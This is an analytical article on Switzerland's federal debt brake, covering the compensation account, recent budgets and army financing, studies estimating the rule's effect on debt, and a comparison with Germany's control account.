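To repay 26 billion francs by the end of 2035, the government needs to reduce the deficit by 2.6 billion a year, five times as much as in 2025. Extending the deadline to 2039 would lower this to about 1.9 billion a year. Offsetting half of the deficit would not necessarily have lowered the yearly repayment. About 13 billion would remain today, but if parliament had set an eight-year deadline, the government would have to repay this by 2030, which also comes to 2.6 billion a year.

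Le News' *Swiss finance minister defends austerity despite surprise surplus in 2025* (2026) reports projected structural deficits of 2 to 4 billion francs a year for 2027 to 2029, even with a savings programme and higher VAT. The government must close these gaps to comply with the ceiling before it can repay anything. The Federal Finance Administration later forecast a structural surplus of 185 million for 2027, with no exceptional spending. It also expects an extra 333 million from the National Bank, about a quarter of the amount originally planned. Together, these would reduce the deficit by 518 million.

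Because the act sets no yearly minimum, the government can continue at this pace for now. If it repays about 0.5 billion francs a year until 2030, it will have to repay 4.7 billion a year from 2031 to 2035. That is close to the 5 billion a year it tried to avoid in 2022. Parliament could then extend the deadline, lower the ceilings or use the old credit after all.

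## Deficits since 2022 and ways around the tally

According to the Federal Finance Administration, the structural deficits of 2022 and 2023 were the Confederation's first since 2005. After them, the compensation account still held about 20 billion francs. Two years of structural surpluses came next:

| Million francs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary balance | −672 | +817 | +1,185 |
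| Deficit allowed because of the weak economy | 238 | 504 | 262 |
| Structural balance | −434 | +1,321 | +1,446 |

Savings can't explain much of this turnaround. The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Der Bundeshaushalt im Überblick* reports that ordinary spending rose 4.0% in 2024, when the economy grew 2.2% in nominal terms. Ordinary receipts rose faster, by 5.9%, and the direct federal tax alone brought in 2.0 billion francs more than the year before. The 2025 budget left only 29 million francs of room under the ceiling, and the economy grew more slowly than forecast. The year still ended with a large surplus, mainly because of the late tax money from Geneva.

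The two deficits had no consequences under Article 17 because the compensation account had enough credit to absorb them. If the account had stood at zero at the end of 2021, it would have been overdrawn by 1.6 billion francs after 2022, 2.0 billion after 2023 and 0.7 billion after 2024, before the 2025 surplus cleared the shortfall. Until then, the government would have had to plan for lower ceilings, but it would not have faced a deadline because the shortfall was below the 6% threshold of about 4.8 billion.

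### Why the government still had to save

Parliament can't budget against the compensation account's credit of 20 billion francs, so it couldn't cover the spending above the ceiling in the financial plans for 2027 and later with that credit.

The law requires only the budget to comply with the ceiling, not the financial plan for the years after it. In its 2013 review, the Federal Council nevertheless set itself the rule that a plan may contain a structural deficit only if the government can remove it in the normal budget process. It described three tools for doing so:

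| Tool | Time needed | Likely savings, million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on approved credits | Very little | Up to about 500 |
| Targeted cuts in the draft budget | About 5 months | 500 to 800 |
| Savings programme with changes to the law | At least 9 to 12 months | 800 or more |

According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office, the third tool is for deficits in the plan that are too large to correct in the annual budget. The Council decides whether it wants a relief package, and if it does, the Finance Administration drafts one separately from the budget.

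Relief Package 27 (*Entlastungspaket 27*) was a programme of this kind. The Federal Council proposed savings of 2.4 to 3.1 billion francs a year for 2027 to 2029. Parliament removed about 40% of them:

| Stage | Savings per year, billion francs |
|---|---|
| Federal Council's proposal | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Council of States, December 2025 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Final version, March 2026 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

The Council of States made the larger cut. According to SRF's *Die Wintersession im Zeichen des Spardrucks*, the cantons lobbied successfully against several measures and saved the subsidies for their buildings programme. The chamber also rejected the only two measures that would have raised revenue.

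The National Council then reduced the savings by almost another 8%. Watson's *Das Sparprogramm des Bundes wurde bereits um 40 Prozent reduziert* lists the council's changes, which included dropping cuts to environmental protection and adult education. The council also rejected its finance committee's proposals to cut farming support and raise new revenue, including 175 million francs from higher import duties on food. It passed the package by 126 votes to 62, with the Social Democrats and Greens opposed.

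Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter warned that parliament would have to find every franc it removed from the package somewhere else. Cuts were likely to fall on education, development aid and farming, where neither laws nor contracts fix spending. Swissinfo's *Räte bereinigen abgespecktes Entlastungspaket für die Bundeskasse* reports that the final version was expected to leave a structural deficit of nearly 600 million francs in the 2027 budget. The Greens decided not to force a referendum, so the package did not need a popular vote.

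In February 2026 the Swiss Federal Council estimated that the 2027 budget would exceed the ceiling by about 2 billion francs without the package. By the summer, expected tax receipts had risen so much that the government could submit a budget without a further savings programme. Similarly, in September 2010 the Council announced a savings programme worth up to 1.7 billion a year, but suspended the part it had not yet carried out after that year's receipts came in 1.5 billion above expectations. Large savings take so long to prepare that the budget gap can change before they take effect.

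Even with the better forecast, the 2027 budget would have exceeded the ceiling by about 1.2 billion francs without the package, which saves 1.4 billion that year. Those savings are good evidence that the ceiling constrains politicians while the account holds a large credit, but they don't show whether politicians would repay an overdrawn account.

### The 2027 budget

The Federal Finance Administration calculated the 2027 budget with a cyclical factor of 1.007, which permits an ordinary deficit of 653 million francs. The government planned a deficit of 469 million, which left 185 million of leeway. By the time the budget reached parliament, the planned deficit had grown to 486 million and the leeway had shrunk to about 167 million, according to Blick's *Im Parlament beginnt der Krieg um die Budget-Milliarden*. The remaining leeway is less than 0.2% of planned spending of 93.8 billion.

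On 3 December 2026 the National Council rejected the whole 2027 budget by 113 votes to 65, with 7 abstentions. Its finance committee had recommended this by 15 votes to 9. The Swiss People's Party voted with the Social Democrats and Greens against the budget. Moneycab's *Nationalrat lehnt Voranschlag 2027 mit klarem Mehr ab* reports that the People's Party wanted to spend less on foreign aid, asylum and federal staff and more on security, while the left wanted more for climate protection and development aid and less for weapons. The council had already turned down both sets of demands. Its final vote also voided all the changes it had made to the budget.

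Both camps wanted to move money within the total, so the vote was hardly a rejection of the spending ceiling. The committee's vice-president, Simon Stadler of the Centre party, cited the debt brake as the reason parliament had to compromise, according to Moneycab's *Nationalratskommission sagt Nein zum Bundesbudget für 2027*. But a fixed total makes such deadlocks more likely, because each side can get more money for its own priorities only by taking it from the other's.

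The rejection left Switzerland without an approved budget for 2027, but it was not final. The Council of States was due to start again from the government's draft, which its finance committee supported by 11 votes to 0 with one abstention. If that chamber approved a budget, the National Council would debate it again on 14 December. A second rejection would send the budget back to the government, and parliament would need an interim budget for the first quarter.

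Cash's *Ein Ja und ein Nein sind Ausgangspunkte für die Budgetdebatte* reports that, according to the Finance Administration, no law specifies what an interim budget should look like. The Administration found that the country had been without a budget seven times since 1872, most recently for 1975, and that parliament made ad hoc decisions each time. All seven cases predate the debt brake, so it has never operated without a budget.

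### Refugee costs and the exemption

Such a tight ceiling creates an incentive to count spending elsewhere. Since 2022, the largest regular item outside the ordinary budget has been the money that the Confederation pays the cantons for people from Ukraine with protection status. The government justified the exemption by arguing that their arrival was outside its control and that the cost was too high for the ordinary budget. It exempted 1.1 billion francs in 2023, 1.4 billion in 2024 and 0.7 billion in 2025, which was about half of that year's total cost. The 2026 budget exempts 470 million. From 2027, the whole cost has to fit under the ordinary ceiling.

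Frank Marty of economiesuisse told SWI swissinfo.ch in 2023 that the idea of "cheating the debt brake by building up extraordinary expenses" had taken hold. He noted that there had been no extraordinary spending between the financial crisis and the pandemic. His objection grows stronger over time, because a cost that recurs every year is no longer unexpected. If the refugee costs had counted as ordinary spending, the 2023 structural deficit would have been about 1.5 billion francs instead of 0.4 billion, and the 2024 surplus would have disappeared.

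"Cheating" is too strong a word for this case, because officials debited every franc to the amortisation account, where the spending stayed on record and still had to be repaid. The government also reduced the exempted share and then ended the exemption. The minimum size for an exemption helped, since another bill as small as the one for 2026 would barely have qualified in 2027.

A payment to the federal railways, SBB, is harder to defend. In 2025 the government booked a capital injection of 850 million francs as extraordinary. It was large enough and a one-off, so it may count as a payment peak under the act. But the Confederation owns the company and can choose when to give it capital. If the ordinary budget had included this payment and the refugee costs, 2025 would have ended with a small structural deficit instead of a surplus of 1.4 billion. The budget had only 29 million francs of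 room, so the government could hardly have included both, and the exemption spared it from having to find savings.

### Central bank profits

Classification can also make the rule stricter, as it did with money from the Swiss National Bank. The bank paid the Confederation nothing in 2023 and 2024, and 1 billion francs in 2025. Officials counted the basic amount of 667 million as ordinary receipts, which raise the ceiling. They booked the other 333 million as extraordinary, so it went towards the pandemic debt. They did the same with 237 million francs the bank passed on from unexchanged old banknotes.

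If the government had counted all of this as ordinary, it could have spent 570 million francs more in 2025 without breaking the formula. Real receipts would have backed that spending, but they are unreliable, as the two years without a payment show. Keeping the additional money out of the ordinary budget stops that budget from depending on it.

In 2026 the security committee of the Council of States considered paying for weapons partly with National Bank dividends and rejected the idea by 3 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Members on the right later proposed an extraordinary payment from the bank or a sale of shares in Swisscom, the telecoms company, but the chamber rejected both. Either would have provided cash for the army without new taxes, but would have used assets or receipts that could otherwise reduce federal debt.

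### Loans, funds and institutions outside the budget

The exemption at least leaves an entry in the second account, but a loan from the federal treasury to a fund or a public company may not appear in either account. In its 2013 review, the Federal Council listed these loans first among the instruments that can bypass the debt brake. It also listed funds, special legislation such as the schedule of 2003, and institutions with their own accounts.

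The accounting treatment of federal loans to the unemployment insurance fund changed, but their purpose did not. Between 1993 and 1998 the Confederation lent the fund 7.6 billion francs through the federal accounts, and the fund repaid everything by 2002. After the law changed in 1999, the fund received Treasury loans instead, which did not appear in the financing statement that the debt brake later used. The loans let the insurance pay benefits in a slump without cutting them or raising contributions immediately, but federal debt rose in the meantime without a debit to the compensation account.

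The largest loans went to the fund for major railway projects. The Council expected them to reach 8 billion francs in 2016 and the fund to repay them between 2019 and about 2030. It accepted that they raised gross debt, but argued that they did not permanently circumvent the debt brake because the law assured repayment. The loans also left net debt unchanged, since the Confederation counted its claim on the fund as an asset.

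The Federal Audit Office was more cautious at first. Its report on the 2009 accounts said that the fund's ability to repay the loans should be re-examined if the government postponed repayment again beyond 2017. Repayment was postponed again, but in its report on the 2012 accounts the office essentially accepted the delays because parliament had approved them. That approval settles whether the delays were lawful, but not whether the fund could repay. The Council conceded that the repeated postponements suggested some political risk and recommended granting such loans very sparingly.

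If the Confederation borrows 8 billion francs and lends it to a fund, gross debt rises by 8 billion but net debt doesn't change, so net debt is a poor check on this kind of borrowing. The Council's review defines the debt brake's target as gross debt, and by that measure the loan puts the Confederation off target until the fund repays it.

Funds that can't borrow are much less of a problem. About half of federal investment goes through funds for railways, roads, energy and similar purposes, which invest money they have received from the budget. The deposits count against the ceiling but the later spending doesn't, so the tally records each franc once, when it enters the fund. The Council cited a planned fund for Gripen fighter jets as a good model because the government would have had to save the money in advance. It wanted to rule out borrowing by funds in principle.

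Guarantees are harder to record, because the Confederation pays nothing when it promises to cover somebody else's losses. The bill may arrive years later, probably in a crisis, when parliament can declare the spending extraordinary. During the debate on Relief Package 27, the National Council voted against making systemically important banks pay the Confederation for the risk they create, and the tally records neither that risk nor the vote.

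Social insurance and state companies have their own accounts, so their debts stay outside the federal calculation until the Confederation has to help. The Council recommended separate fiscal rules for the social insurance funds, as unemployment insurance already had. Horni, Yerly and Trinkler, in *Debt containment rules in the era of true and fair accounting*, found the same problem in the cantons. They interviewed senior finance officials in Lucerne, St Gallen and Zurich, none of which includes its cantonal bank in its consolidated accounts, although international standards would require it. They found no sign that the cantons had excluded the banks to satisfy their debt brakes. But governments elsewhere could choose which institutions to include for that purpose, and in Lucerne the cantonal parliament can change the selection fairly easily.

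### Borrowing for the army

Army spending has been the main test of these boundaries since 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led most of parliament to support higher defence spending, but members disagreed about who should pay for it. In September 2024 the National Council approved 29.8 billion francs for the army over four years, 4 billion more than the government had requested.

Martin Candinas of the Centre party proposed a fund financed with 10 billion francs of Treasury loans. The fund would have run until 2035, and the army would have repaid the loans from its ordinary budget by 2045. Candinas considered this compatible with the debt brake, according to Swissinfo's *Nationalrat will höhere Armeeausgaben andernorts kompensieren*. The repayments would have counted under later spending ceilings. If the army had repaid the loans evenly over the ten years after 2035, it would have paid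 1 billion francs a year for weapons it already had.

The National Council preferred to make offsetting cuts, by 110 votes to 78. It wanted to reduce the cantons' share of direct federal tax and save on foreign aid and federal staff. Cash's *Parlament will für höhere Armeeausgaben andernorts sparen* attributes the fund's defeat to the Centre party, most of whose members turned against a plan that came from their own ranks. The Social Democrat Fabian Molina accused them of being afraid of their own courage.

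Two years later, a fund that can borrow was no longer controversial in the Council of States' security committee. The Federal Council wanted to raise VAT by 0.5 percentage points for twelve years to pay for 24 billion francs of weapons, and to cap the fund's borrowing at 6 billion. Cash's *Pfisters Plan im Gegenwind* reports that the committee preferred a VAT increase of 0.2 points and a cap of 12 billion. From the eighth year, the cap would fall by 1.2 billion a year, reaching zero just before the fund closes at the end of 2045. The committee believed its plan could comply with the debt brake.

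In September 2026 the Council of States accepted this approach by 25 votes to 17. It also wanted half of any future budget surpluses to go to security. Blick's *Ständerat ringt sich zu Armeefinanzierung durch* reports that the council's own members admitted this relied partly on hope, and that the surpluses were meant for the pandemic debt. Half of the 2025 structural surplus was about 0.7 billion francs. If the government had given that to the fund, the amortisation account's deficit would have grown by 0.2 billion instead of shrinking by 0.5 billion.

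On 1 December the National Council narrowly backed the smaller VAT increase, combined with surpluses and money from the budget. The Liberals and the People's Party wanted no tax increase and proposed using 400 million francs a year of existing VAT, 330 million of unused credits, 200 million from foreign aid and 400 million from the cantons' tax share. Cash's *Nationalrat will für Rüstungsausgaben Mehrwertsteuer erhöhen* quotes Matthias Jauslin of the Green Liberals as replying that nobody could order more security and pretend it cost nothing.

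The two chambers still disagreed about whether the fund could start borrowing before voters had approved the tax. There was good reason to doubt that voters would approve it, since they had rejected a VAT increase for pensions only days earlier. The vote on the army's increase was not expected until 2028. On 2 December the Council of States decided by 28 votes to 15 that the fund could borrow before the vote. If voters rejected the tax, the fund's maximum size would fall by 800 million francs a year until parliament found another solution, which the government would have to propose within a year.

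The Social Democrat Franziska Roth objected that borrowing before the money was secured would undo the debt brake through the back door. Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* also quotes the committee's spokesman, Mathias Zopfi of the Greens, who called the plan somewhat daring but said it would keep the whole project from failing if the tax was rejected. Defence minister Martin Pfister warned that delay would make the weapons much more expensive.

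Roth's objection is strong by the government's own standard of 2013, that funds should not borrow because repayment depends on later politicians. The fund could owe 12 billion francs, equal to 60% of the credit in the compensation account, before the ordinary budget had paid for most of what the army bought. The falling loan limit is a safeguard, but parliament can change it by ordinary law. The bill went back to the National Council, which still had to decide whether the fund must wait for a popular vote.

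## How much of the fall in debt the rule explains

Gross federal debt was 124 billion francs in 2003, the debt brake's first year, and 112 billion in 2012. It kept falling until the pandemic:

| End of year | Gross debt, billion francs | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 124 | 27.5% |
| 2005 | 130 | |
| 2012 | 112 | 19.0% |
| 2016 | 99 | 15% |
| 2019 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 109 | |

The 2016 figures come from Sturm, Brülhart and colleagues (2017), *Gutachten zur Ergänzung der Schuldenbremse*, a report by experts the government asked to review the rule. The report gives the 2003 ratio as 26%, so the table slightly overstates the fall to 2016. Alliance Sud writes that net debt rose during the pandemic and has been falling again since 2023.

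Most of the fall in the debt-to-GDP ratio up to 2012 came from GDP growth. If debt had stayed at 124 billion francs, the ratio would still have dropped to 21.0%. Growth therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 8.5 percentage points, and lower debt for the other 2.0. But debt had nearly trebled in the 1990s, so even holding it constant would have been a big change. Measuring the rule's effect therefore requires knowing how debt would have changed without it.

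### Building a Switzerland without the rule

Economists have tried to work this out with the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison country out of several real ones. They choose weights so that the weighted average of the other countries resembles Switzerland as closely as possible before the rule began. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The estimated effect in any later year is the gap that opens up:

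effect = Swiss value − weighted average of the comparison countries

Suppose the mix follows the Swiss budget balance closely until 2001, and that in 2005 Switzerland has a surplus of 0.5% of GDP while the mix has a deficit of 1.5%. The estimated effect for that year is then 2 percentage points of GDP. This estimate is right only if Switzerland would have kept behaving like the mix without the rule.

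In *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, Pfeil and Feld (2016) applied the method to the cyclically adjusted budget balance. They built a mix from 23 candidate countries to match Switzerland over 1995 to 2001. Four countries made up 85% of the mix: Ireland (29%), Slovakia (24%), the Netherlands (18%) and Israel (15%). From 2003 to 2007, the Swiss balance was better than the mix's by an average of 3.7% of GDP. The journal version (Pfeil and Feld, 2024), which has the same title, reports the same effect.

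To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had introduced a debt brake in 2002. Of the 24 countries, Switzerland departed most from its earlier pattern. If the rule had no effect, Switzerland would still rank first by chance about 4% of the time.

The other checks are less reassuring. Removing the countries with the smallest weights left Switzerland in first place, but those countries had contributed almost nothing to the mix. Removing Israel raised the effect to 5.8 points. Without Slovakia, the mix no longer resembled Switzerland before 2003, and the typical error nearly tripled, so the result depends heavily on Slovakia, which was changing quickly.

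Sixteen of the 23 comparison countries also introduced or changed a fiscal rule between 1995 and 2007, or came under the EU's rules. Pfeil and Feld argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because such rules should have improved those countries' budgets too. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the rules worked.

### An effect that looks too large

In 2003, 3.7% of Swiss GDP was about 17 billion francs, or a third of federal spending. Parliament passed a relief programme to get back under the ceiling, and it cut about 3 billion. It is hard to see which decisions could have produced the other 14 billion.

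The 2016 paper's adjustment for the business cycle may be part of the answer. The paper subtracts the whole output gap, the percentage by which GDP is above or below trend, from the budget balance as a percentage of GDP. Pfeil and Feld justify this with the debt brake's assumption that receipts move in proportion to GDP. But federal receipts are only about a tenth of GDP, so a 1% fall in GDP should worsen the balance by about 0.1% of GDP, not the 1% that the adjustment implies.

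In the earlier example of a weak year, trend GDP is 800 billion francs, actual GDP is 784 billion and the permitted deficit is 1.6 billion. This budget is exactly in structural balance by the debt brake's formula, but the paper's formula gives it a structural surplus of 1.8% of GDP. In a boom, the paper's formula errs the other way and shows a structural deficit that doesn't exist. So if the comparison countries had a bigger boom than Switzerland, the difference would look like a benefit of the Swiss rule. Ireland, which has the largest weight, had a very big boom before its crash in 2008. Repeating the test for other countries doesn't remove the problem, because it uses the same formula.

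The paper's results for debt also fit badly with an effect of this size. If the budget had been better by 3.7% of GDP every year, debt should have been about 11 points of GDP lower by the end of 2005. Pfeil and Feld found that Swiss federal debt was higher than the comparison country's from 2003 to 2005, which they put down to the difficult start. The comparison country for debt was a different mix from the one for the budget, mostly Luxembourg and France, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Swiss debt later fell below the comparison country's, but by then the financial crisis was pushing up debt in France. Pfeil and Feld concluded that they could say hardly anything about how Swiss debt would have developed without the rule.

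Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020) were more confident in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*. Using the same method, they found that the rule lowered the debt ratio by an average of 2.5 points until 2010. They found no sign that the Confederation had done this by pushing debt onto the cantons and municipalities or by cutting investment.

If that 2.5 points is the average gap over the period, debt in 2010 would have been perhaps 15 to 30 billion francs higher without the rule. Feld (2023), in *Schuldenbremsen*, slides for the debt brake's twentieth anniversary, instead presents the result as 2.5 points every year, or 19.7 points in total, which would be well over 100 billion francs.

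The second reading fits better with another result that Feld cites from the same study, an improvement of 2.4 points a year in the budget balance. But it is much harder to believe, because it implies that without the rule, debt would have risen by about 100 billion francs in the seven years to 2010, when the economy was mostly growing well. Debt rose by just over 60 billion in the nine years to 1999, most of them bad for the economy.

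### The 400 billion francs

The best-known claim about the debt brake seems to rest on the larger reading. According to Avenir Suisse's *CHF 400 bn. of higher public debt*, a short item from the Swiss think tank, federal debt would probably be over 400 billion francs without the rule, almost three times its current level. economiesuisse repeated the figure in December 2025. Both cite the study by Salvi and colleagues and follow-up work by the same researchers, so the repetition is not independent confirmation. Michele Salvi also wrote Avenir Suisse's fact sheet, *The debt brake*.

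The fact sheet bases the figure on a comparison group of OECD countries and plots what debt would have been without the rule up to about 2020. It doesn't show the calculation, but a rough one comes close to the result. An extra 2.5 points of GDP a year from 2003 to 2020 adds up to 45% of GDP, or about 315 billion francs. Adding this to actual debt of about 100 billion gives a little over 400 billion.

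However Avenir Suisse arrived at its number, the number is right only if Swiss debt without the debt brake would have followed the other countries' debt for another ten years after the published estimate ends. Those years include the euro crisis, which Switzerland would have avoided even with a looser budget. Pfeil and Feld declined to draw conclusions about debt after 2008 for much the same reason.

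The claim that this debt would cost over 4 billion francs more in interest each year also depends on an assumed average rate of 1.5%. At the 0.3% that the Confederation paid on ten-year bonds in 2025, the extra interest would be about 0.8 billion. Investors would probably demand a higher rate from a government that owed almost three times as much, so the true figure could be well above that.

Researchers have had a similar argument about Germany's national debt brake, which Feld and others studied using synthetic control. Muehlenweg (2024), in *Die Schuldenbremse*, objects that Germany doesn't meet the conditions for the method. A refined version of the method pointed to lower public investment under the German rule. This is another case in which the choice of set-up affected the answer, though it doesn't refute the Swiss studies.

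### Growth, windfalls and interest rates

Beljean and Geier accept that the rule doesn't deserve all the credit, since strong growth made it quite easy to comply with. Paetz and Truger (2015), in *The wrong role model*, call the reduction in debt remarkable but attribute it mainly to favourable circumstances outside the rule.

Growth, though, produces a surplus that can reduce debt in francs only when forecasters don't expect it. If they expect higher receipts, the spending ceiling rises too and parliament can spend the money, which it largely did. According to Avenir Suisse's fact sheet, real federal spending per person is about 20% higher than in 2003. Expected growth still lowers the debt ratio by raising GDP, and it makes the rule easier to follow.

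Beljean and Geier's best evidence for the rule is that the boom of 2005 to 2008 produced large surpluses, whereas governments did not save in the good years of the 1980s. They admit that there are too few years for a reliable statistical test. Still, the difference appears where the rule should have an effect, because the ceiling should prevent governments from spending the proceeds of a boom.

The withholding tax receipts and unspent money that filled the compensation account also reduced the debt. By the end of 2016 the account held 26 billion francs, and debt was 25 billion lower than in 2003. The withholding tax receipts were luck, but the rule stopped parliament from treating past surpluses as money for the next budget. Without it, a run of good results would have been an obvious argument for planning a deficit. The windfall and the rule therefore jointly caused the fall in debt, and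 there is no sensible way to calculate how much each contributed.

Falling interest rates probably mattered less. A fall of one percentage point on 124 billion francs of debt saves about 1.2 billion a year once the government has renewed all its bonds. But interest counts as spending under the ceiling, so the government can spend any saving it foresees on other things. Cheaper borrowing therefore reduced the debt only when interest costs came in below budget. Beljean and Geier estimate that lower interest costs had allowed about 1 billion francs of other spending by 2012.

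### Earlier reforms and thrifty voters

Switzerland had already tried to restrain spending in the 1990s, before the debt brake. Sturm and colleagues list savings packages from 1992 to 1994 and a "spending brake" from 1995. The spending brake, which still applies, requires a majority of all members in each chamber to approve new subsidies and commitments that cost more than 20 million francs once or 2 million a year. Sturm and colleagues judge that these measures did not reduce the deficit by much. The measures may have helped later, but they can hardly explain why surpluses appeared only from 2006.

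A better reason to doubt the comparison with the 1990s is that some of the debt came from one-off costs, such as payments into pension funds, which ended in 2003. Debt would have grown more slowly after that under any rule. A mix of other countries cannot reproduce such costs, and Pfeil and Feld's comparison country did not match a temporary rise in Swiss debt between 1997 and 1999.

Voters' preferences are harder to rule out as a rival explanation. The Swiss may simply have wanted lower debt, which could have led to both the rule and the surpluses. Pfeil and Feld reply that such preferences are stable, so a thrifty electorate would already have influenced budgets before 2003, and the matching would have picked countries with similar habits. They also cite Krogstrup and Wälti (2008), who found that cantonal fiscal rules still affected budgets after controlling for voters' preferences.

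The reply accounts for a lasting preference for lower debt but not for a change in opinion, which a decade of trebling debt could well have caused. But Swiss voters had backed sound finances before without much result. They accepted the duty to repay debt in 1958, and in 1998, 70.7% of them voted for the 2001 budget target. Wanting lower debt was evidently not enough without a rule that fixed an amount for each budget.

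Salvi and colleagues argue that approval in a referendum helped make the rule enforceable. An early draft, *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt?* (Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid, 2018), lists culture, enforceability and political institutions as reasons the result may not apply to other countries. If that is right, the Swiss estimate reflects the combined effect of the rule and voters' support for it.

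### What research on other rules adds

More than 100 countries had fiscal rules by 2021, so researchers can study many more cases than Switzerland. Brändle and Elsener, who both work for the Federal Finance Administration, surveyed this research in *Do fiscal rules matter?* (2024). They found that fiscal rules are associated with better budget balances, lower debt, steadier spending and more accurate forecasts.

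The main weakness, as they acknowledge, is that governments that care about debt are also more likely to adopt a rule, and some may adopt one when they already expect their finances to recover. They cite Heinemann and colleagues (2018), who analyzed 30 studies and found that rules did seem to restrain budgets, but that studies that ignored this problem tended to overestimate the effect.

Switzerland fits that pattern in part. According to Sturm and colleagues, the 2001 target was meant to nearly balance the budget before the debt brake began. The government thus planned to introduce the rule when it would be easy to keep, but the slump of 2002 gave the rule a harder start than its designers had intended.

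The cantons offer a better test, because they share a country but adopted different rules at different times. Burret and Feld (2016), in *Effects of Fiscal Rules*, found lower deficits in cantons with debt brakes. The effect was stronger for the part of the budget that the rule targeted, as one would expect if the rules were lowering the deficits.

The debt brake probably lowered federal debt, but the published estimates of the effect are probably too high. The 400 billion franc figure is closer to an extrapolation than a finding.

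### What the account itself contributed

All of these studies test a whole rule. The Swiss package includes the yearly ceiling, the adjustment for the business cycle, the compensation account, the special majority for exceptions and the backing of a referendum. None of the estimates can separate the effect of one part from the effects of the others.

Simulations, several of which Pfeil and Feld summarise, come closest to isolating the ceiling's effect. Geier (2004) applied the formula to three artificial economies, one with regular cycles, one with random cycles and one that drifted at random, and the budget nearly always balanced in the long run. Bruchez (2003) found that small deficits would remain on average. Schips and colleagues (2003), using figures for 1988 to 2001, found that debt might, but would not necessarily, return to its starting level. If governments obey the ceiling and forecasts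 are right on average, the formula roughly stabilises debt without the compensation account. The account is needed when forecasts tend to overestimate receipts or offices overspend, and neither happened for long.

Since the account has never been overdrawn, the government has never had to shrink a budget to repay a debit. A ceiling without an account would have allowed the same budgets, unless the threat of repayment changed how people behaved. The most likely change would be in receipts forecasts, because the account removes the incentive to overestimate them. But these forecasts tended to be too low even before the debt brake.

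Parliament's refusal to carry credits forward into later budgets reduced debt more than the compensation account did, since the account recorded the result. If parliament had carried them forward, much of the 26 billion francs would have gone on spending or tax cuts.

The account may still have had a less visible influence. Debrun and colleagues (2008), whom Pfeil and Feld cite, value it because it keeps repeated deviations from being forgotten. Beljean and Geier put more weight on the ceiling. They think having a clear target matters more than how officials calculate it, because the finance minister can hold the other ministers to a clear target.

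The American states offer more direct evidence. Bohn and Inman (1996) studied 47 states from 1970 to 1991 and found that strong rules improved budgets, especially rules that forbid a state to carry a deficit into the next year. This supports checking actual results as well as budgets, as the Swiss account does. It offers much less evidence about letting a government carry a deficit forward and repay it slowly, which those American rules prohibit. Hou and Smith (2009) found that states tended to avoid carrying deficits forward even where no law required it, so habit may explain some of the effect.

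The cantons could provide a proper test of whether carrying deviations forward matters. Feld counts 25 of the 26 with fiscal rules in 2023, in many different designs. Researchers would need to compare cantons that introduced a duty to make up past overruns without changing their yearly limit with similar cantons that introduced no such duty. If carrying deviations forward matters, the first group should forecast receipts more cautiously from then on and spend less in the years after an overrun. Cantons often change several provisions at once, so few may have introduced the duty alone.

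The 2006 reset offers a rough substitute at the federal level. In 2007 the account started from zero, and the government would have had to repay any debit. A few years later the account held so much credit that a debit had no consequences. If the threat of repayment restrained the government, the 2007 and 2008 budgets should have left more room below the ceiling than budgets did once the account held a large credit. The 2025 budget, with 29 million francs to spare, fits that idea, but by then refugee and army costs would have used up the room whatever the account held.

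## Other ledgers that carry overruns forward: Germany, the EU and the Kyoto Protocol

Switzerland has never had to repay an overdrawn compensation account, so its record can't show how well repayment works. Three other systems carry overruns forward. Germany tracks federal borrowing, the European Union tracks its members' spending, and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, tracked greenhouse gas emissions.

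| | Switzerland | Germany | EU | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Spending above or below the recalculated ceiling | Borrowing above or below the recalculated limit | Spending growth above or below an agreed path | Emissions above or below a five-year allowance |
| Who keeps it | Federal Finance Administration | Federal government | European Commission | Treaty bodies |
| Threshold | 6% of federal spending | 1% of GDP by statute, 1.5% in the constitution | 0.3% of GDP in a year or 0.6% in total | Any excess |
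| Deadline | Three years above the threshold, none below | None, and repayment only in upswings | Only in a deficit procedure | The next commitment period |
| Use of credits | Offset later debits | Offset later debits | Offset debits in the total, but not in the yearly test | Carry over or sell |
| Result | Never overdrawn | First debit in 2025, no repayment | Large exemptions for defence | Canada left, no deduction ever made |

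### Germany's overdraft

Germany adopted its debt brake in 2009 and has applied it since the 2011 budget. The rule limits borrowing instead of spending. The federal government may borrow 0.35% of GDP in a normal year, more in a weak economy and less in a boom. It also adjusts the limit for loans and shareholdings that it buys or sells. After the year ends, officials recalculate the limit with the actual GDP figures and book the difference between that limit and actual borrowing to the control account (*Kontrollkonto*).

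Germany's constitution requires the government to repay any debit balance above 1.5% of GDP, in a way that suits the state of the economy. A statute sets a stricter threshold of 1%. When the debit exceeds that threshold, the government must lower the next year's borrowing limit by the excess, but by no more than 0.35% of GDP a year, and only when output is rising relative to the economy's normal capacity. If the account were overdrawn by 1.5% of GDP, repaying the excess of 0.5% would take two years of upswing, and repayment wouldn't start during a long slump.

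This largely removes the danger of forced savings in a recession, which the Swiss three-year deadline leaves open. But the German government has no duty to pay back the amount below the threshold, whereas the Swiss constitution requires the whole shortfall to be made good eventually. *Zur Bedeutung eines positiven Saldos des Kontrollkontos für die Nettoneuverschuldung des Bundes* (2015), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, compares this amount to a bank overdraft. The German threshold is also higher, at 1% of GDP. On 2024 GDP, that is about 43 billion euros, or almost 9% of federal spending in 2025.

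### A debit in a year of lower borrowing

The control account had its first debit in 2025, even though the government borrowed much less than planned. According to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Jahresabschluss Bundeshaushalt 2025* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament's budget committee, the result was:

| Billion euros | Budget | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing limit | 49.8 | 37.9 | −11.9 |
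| Borrowing that counts towards the limit | 49.8 | 38.3 | −11.5 |
| Overrun | 0 | 0.4 | |

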